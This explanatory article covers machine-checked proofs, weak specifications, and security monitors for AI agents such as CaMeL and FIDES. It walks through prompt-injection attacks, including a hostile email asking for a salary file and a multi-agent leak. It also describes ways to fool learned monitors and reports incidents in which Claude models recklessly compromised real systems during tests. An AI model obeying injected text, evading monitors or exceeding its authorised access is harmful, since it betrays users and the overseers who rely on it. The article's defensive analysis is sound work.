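4. **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels in different programming languages accepted it, including Lean's own, con-leche and con-ron.

The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof, which took up 61.6 gigabytes and contained only data. Lean source files, by contrast, can run programs while they compile, and a malicious one could interfere with the checker or delete the user's files.

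Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the individual checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results from the first day:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Axioms used | only Lean's three standard ones |
| Copy of Mathlib | 8,322 files, identical to the official ones |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | accepted the whole export in 28 minutes |
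| con-leche, newest version | accepted the whole export in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, file by file | accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |

The third row alone would not have been enough, because Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-cutting bug. Nanoda and con-leche independently supported the result. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support a kind of data type used in the proof, so they gave no verdict, which is the safe way for a checker to fail.

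Claude contributed to the proof and to con-leche, and both Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude Code for their checks. If Claude made the same error in all these places, it could in theory hide a flaw. But Bailey's nanoda is an independent program, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published what anyone would need to repeat their work. Repeating a check can be difficult, as Buzzard found with Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its 13 million lines needed more memory than his computer had, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes. Anyone who runs a check on the prover's machine has to trust that machine too.

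On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels Rubinstein ran accepted it the next day. His computers could not use comparator's sandbox, which isolates hostile code from the rest of the machine, but Sutherland's sandboxed check gave the same result.

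The checks establish that the theorem is true without explaining why. Mathematicians will want an explanation, but nobody needs one to trust the result. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still depended on 13 statements it did not prove.

### Programs and weak specifications

The Riemann hypothesis had a short statement that experts had already agreed on, but most programs have no such specification. Suppose someone asks an AI model for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for sorting, but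 far harder to notice for a web browser or a payroll system.

In 2025, models still had trouble writing code, specifications and proofs. Zhe Ye and colleagues tested them on Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in their first results, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0 percent, and a successful proof for only 3.6 percent. In another 2025 benchmark, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, models were given the specification and had to write the code and proof. They succeeded on 27 percent of tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus, and 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose automatic prover fills in many steps.

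AI quickly got better at writing proofs. The 2026 work on seL4 and xv6 differs too much from these tasks for a direct comparison, but a success rate of a few percent now understates what AI can prove.

The specification has therefore become a larger part of the problem. *Who watches the watchers* reports that ten AI agents built the compression library lean-zip. One of the library's two bugs let an attacker make the program fail. The proofs missed it because nobody had specified how the part containing it should behave, so there was no faulty proof for the kernel to reject.

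Writing a specification can also expose mistakes before anyone has a proof. Klaus (2026), in *Posts by Natalie Klaus*, describes two cases from Linux. Her company, Runtime Verification, used AI to verify part of the code that isolates groups of programs from one another, and found a parsing bug while writing the specification. Later, it specified what a filter for certain system requests should see and found a way around the filter's policy. Linux's developers fixed the flaw within a day. Klaus also reports that the AI sped up proofs but sometimes got the specification wrong.

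Other parts of the trusted base are easier to remove. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that, like the one for xv6, does not require trusting the compiler. It covers a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. People still have to specify what the program is supposed to do, because the compiled code does not contain that information.

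### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world outside it.
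- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

Suppose an AI system designs the controller for an insulin pump. The world model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 30 to 50 points. The specification requires the level, g, to stay at or above 70. When g is at least 70, the controller gives u units, where u is (g − 70) / 50 rounded down. The proof takes two lines:

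50u ≤ g − 70, because u is rounded down

g − 50u ≥ 70, so even the largest fall leaves the level at 70 or more

At a blood sugar level of 230, the controller gives 3 units of insulin. The model assumes that each unit lowers the level by at most 50, so the level falls no lower than 80. Nobody has to trust the AI that designed the controller or wrote the proof. But if the patient has been exercising and each unit lowers the level by 60, it falls to 230 − 180 = 50, which is dangerously low. The proof is still valid, but the model's assumption is wrong for this patient.

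Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to symbols and models, and nobody has models of human bodies or societies accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about its starting conditions, such as the state of a particular patient's body.

Social harms are also hard to specify. An AI adviser might tell a customer to put his savings into one company. Whether that is manipulation depends on what the customer wants, what he understands and what the adviser left out. A ban on certain words would be easy to check but would miss most manipulation, and "harmful advice" is too vague to use in a proof.

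Dalrymple and colleagues accept an imperfect model, which can include its own uncertainty so that the proof covers every case within a wide range. If the pump's model had allowed for a fall of up to 60 points per unit, the controller would have given only 2 units at a level of 230, leaving the exercising patient at 110. But other patients would sometimes get less insulin than they need. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they disagree. For the pump, that could mean giving one unit at a time and stopping if the level falls too fast, although nobody can take back a unit already injected.

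These replies are convincing for machines with a limited job, sensors that measure the relevant quantity, and a safe way to stop. They are much less convincing for the adviser, because no sensor measures whether he has manipulated someone. By the time the customer has lost his savings, it may be too late for a monitor to help.

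## Can an AI model be part of the trusted base?

A proof checker lets people use an untrusted AI's mathematics because it checks every step. A similar arrangement is possible for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model works on a task by calling tools, such as functions that read email, run commands or make payments. The model only outputs text that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software around the model decides whether to run the call, so that software is a natural place for a reference monitor.

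*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model the way an operating system treats a user's program, as a subject that may be hostile. The trusted base then includes the operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the monitor and the policy, but not the model. If the monitor checks every call, it can block a forbidden request whether the cause is an attacker's trick, an honest mistake or a flaw in the model's training.

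Writing the rules into the model's instructions does not achieve this. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the rules then reach the model in the same input as the untrusted text they should control, which means the text can override them.

### One hostile email

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to summarize this week's emails about a project and send the summary to Bob, her manager. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send Alice's private salary file to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Like the clerk's Trojan horse, the stranger's text takes effect with somebody else's permissions.

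If the model obeys, it requests a call that emails the file to the stranger. The monitor keeps two labels for every piece of data. One shows whether the data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have influenced it, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines x and y:

readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

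The model made its request after reading the stranger's email, so the request is untrusted. Only Alice and Bob may read the salary file. The monitor can therefore refuse either because untrusted text influenced a request to send email or because the recipient isn't allowed to read the file. It doesn't have to judge whether the email looks suspicious.

The rule against untrusted requests also blocks the summary Alice wanted, because the model has already read the stranger's email. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

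### CaMeL

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model sees Alice's request but none of her email, and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policy functions that examine the call and these labels, then allow or deny the call.

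For Alice's request, the privileged model might write:

```
mail    = read_email(project="X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", mail)
send_email(to="bob", body=summary)
```

The program is complete before the quarantined model reads the mail. The stranger's instruction reaches only that model, so it can corrupt the summary but cannot add a line to the program that sends the salary file.

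The policies guard against attacks on the data. If Alice asks the assistant to send the summary to the address in Carol's latest email, the quarantined model has to find that address, and a hostile email might cause it to return the stranger's instead. The program would still run as written, but the interpreter's records show that the address came from an email and that its owner is not permitted to read the summary, so a policy can stop the call.

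*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan that depends on trusted information. Untrusted data may influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot create a new branch.

AgentDojo is a common test for such defenses, with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software, plus planted injections. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent directs several others. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. No attack succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the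 researchers warn that stronger attacks have worked on every leading model tested in a large public competition.

CaMeL's protection reduced the success rate on 112 tasks about industrial equipment by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. A CaMeL agent has to anticipate surprises in its program, while an ordinary agent can respond to them by making a new call.

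### FIDES

FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call, sees the result and chooses the next. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the data already in the model's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. Before each call, a policy engine applies the two checks from Alice's example.

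Some tasks require the model to learn something about the hidden data. If Alice says "add any meeting request to my calendar", the model has to know whether there is one. It can ask a quarantined model that must answer yes or no, or pick one item from a fixed list. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is a single bit, too little to carry an instruction. A policy may therefore let the agent act on it. Rushby's censor relied on a similar restriction when it let short headers bypass the encryption.

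The guarantee for secrets is weaker than noninterference. If two sets of data differ only in their secrets and the agent makes the same sequence of calls on both, an outsider sees the same results. But the calls themselves can reveal something. If the agent books a flight only when a confidential message confirms a merger, the booking reveals the merger. Costa and colleagues accepted this because full noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. The Orange Book made a similar compromise over slow covert channels.

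The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

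Under attack and without checks, the ordinary agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21. Neither carried out any with the checks on. The checks provide the security but make the agent less useful, and hiding the data recovers some of that usefulness. A better model recovers more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES without checks came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent, compared with 23.7 points for GPT-4o.

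Zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack used, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. Some of the lost tasks are unavoidable under these rules. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids for untrusted files.

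### What the two designs still trust

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | user's request, system prompts, tool descriptions | user's request, system prompts, tool descriptions |
| Data | output of selected tools | any data labeled as trusted |
| Labels | the interpreter's record of sources and readers | code around each tool that labels its output |
| Enforcement | interpreter and policies | planning software, policy engine and policies |

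Garby, Gordon and Sands, cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, found that the interpreter can miss a dependency when untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs. A value may then keep a "trusted" label that it should have lost.

Neither design removes the models from the base for every policy. If the model that plans Alice's task is hostile, it still cannot send her salary file to a stranger when a policy checks the file's readers, so it is outside the base for that policy. But it could delete her calendar after reading only her request, because the monitor would treat the deletion as trusted. The model is therefore inside the base for the policy that the agent does only what Alice wants. Costa and colleagues accordingly list the language models as trusted parts. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies, so their results measure only the separation of the plan from the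 data.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over when one agent directs others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider. Rushby had complained that nobody knew how properties proved of separate parts would combine. For CaMeL, the researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted source of data can lose the guarantee.

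Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack in the test but reduced success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the privileged model's program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, and a tool called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for policy violations. A policy might require a security team to approve isolating a computer from the network. If some path isolates the computer without approval, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model can repair its plan before the agent acts. The diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

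Other monitors use different evidence. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that limit an agent's budget or check the order of its calls. ConfGuard, for agents that help maintain machinery, checks whether the values in a call are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the equipment.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines permission rules and an optional sandbox with a model that assesses each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code's permission rules. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran one network command without approval, so a hostile file could use that command to leak passwords. The paper attributes the flaw to rules that gave the agent more access than its task might need and did not control where secrets could go.

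### A learned judge as the monitor

The monitor could be a second AI model instead of a set of fixed rules. It would read each proposed action and decide whether it is acceptable. Anderson required a monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze completely. Ordinary code can ensure that an agent never acts without the monitor's approval. Tampering is harder to prevent because, even if an attacker can't change the monitor's weights, the monitor has to read text that the attacker or the agent wrote, and that text can influence its decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that using a second model works better than relying on the agent to police itself, but that the second model "remains a soft target".

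Complete analysis is the main obstacle. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, usually that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. Take a tiny network with one input, x:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y stays above 0.45 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. A verification tool first finds separate limits for h₁, which is between 0 and 0.2, and h₂, which is between 0.4 and 0.6. These limits show only that y is at least 0.4, which does not prove the claim. The tool then splits the range at 0.5, where h₁ begins to rise above zero. Up to 0.5, h₁ is 0, so y = 1 − x, which is at least 0.5. From 0.5 upward, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases together prove the claim. A network with k units like h₁ may need as many as 2ᵏ cases, although good tools can handle many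 of them at once.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
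| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | reworded versions of a safe sentence are still classed as safe |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | advice is acceptable for a whole range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | an image keeps its label if every pixel changes very slightly |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | an image keeps its label if some or all of its pixels change slightly |

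The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. The large classifier appeared in just 18 problems, some of which changed only one pixel. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify than other networks of the same size, so the people who set those problems used transformers with few layers. The sentence classifier is the closest to a judge of text, but the proof does not cover the separate language model that first converts each sentence into numbers.

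*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that verification tools work only on small networks so far, though it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for language models, which have billions of parameters. In a competition between verification tools, one tool gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

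Faster tools would not solve the whole problem, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a hostile email or a misleading reply. Proving that small changes to one sentence do not affect the judge's decision would not show that the decision was right.

### Policies that cannot be written as rules

The lack of a definition is also the best argument for a learned judge. Suppose a company forbids its sales agent to mislead customers. The agent truthfully tells a customer that a fund rose 40 percent last year but leaves out that it fell 50 percent the year before. Someone who invested $100 before the fall would have had $50 after the first year and $70 after the second. A check on data sources would find no error, but a model that reads the whole conversation might catch the omission.

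*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends fixed enforcement for policies with a concrete definition and learned enforcement for vague ones, where there may be no alternative. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge for customer service that reads the conversation and checks whether each tool call that would change a record follows the company's policy. If the judge blocks a call, it tells the agent what is missing, such as a question the agent should have asked.

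A company can limit how much it relies on such a judge by combining it with fixed rules:

allow the call only if the rules allow it and the judge allows it

An attacker who fools this judge still cannot send Alice's salary file to a stranger, because the rules forbid it. The judge is inside the trusted base only for the policies that the rules do not cover. If it could also override the rules, it would be inside the base for every policy.

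The judge is more useful against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Suppose it misses one misleading reply in 1,000. If the agent misleads people only by accident, the judge stops nearly all of the harm. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker can also learn from failed attempts, which raises the chance of success further.

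*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a design that puts two learned classifiers inside its trusted base. It acknowledges that nobody has established how well the classifiers resist attack and that the whole base is large.

Another option is to use a model to write the rules in advance. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates written policies into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. Fixed software then enforces the rules, so instructions in an attacker's email cannot override them. But the model may mistranslate the policy, and *NOMOS* (2026) warns that such software will enforce the mistakes exactly as written. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so no program can fully confirm that the formal rules mean what the company intended, and people still have to read them.

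### When the settings are wrong

Correct rules and software can still fail if somebody sets them up wrongly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

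Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A mistake in an environment's settings can break the policy even if the software that enforces them has no flaws, so the settings are part of the trusted base. The Orange Book's glossary made a similar point about the clearances that administrators enter. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists the policy configuration among an agent system's trusted parts and requires a digital signature on it. The signature would reveal later tampering but not a mistake made before signing.

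Once the connection was open, little except the models' judgement protected outside systems. The models had in effect become part of the trusted base for that policy, although nobody had decided to rely on them. One model stopped when it realized that its target was real. Others continued, and Anthropic concluded that they had been reckless and had misread evidence about where they were. When the company later tested its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. But some learned monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

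The mistake also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, but that search missed a fourth from January, which the company identified in August. Automatically trying to reach an outside address from each environment before the test began could have revealed the open connection.
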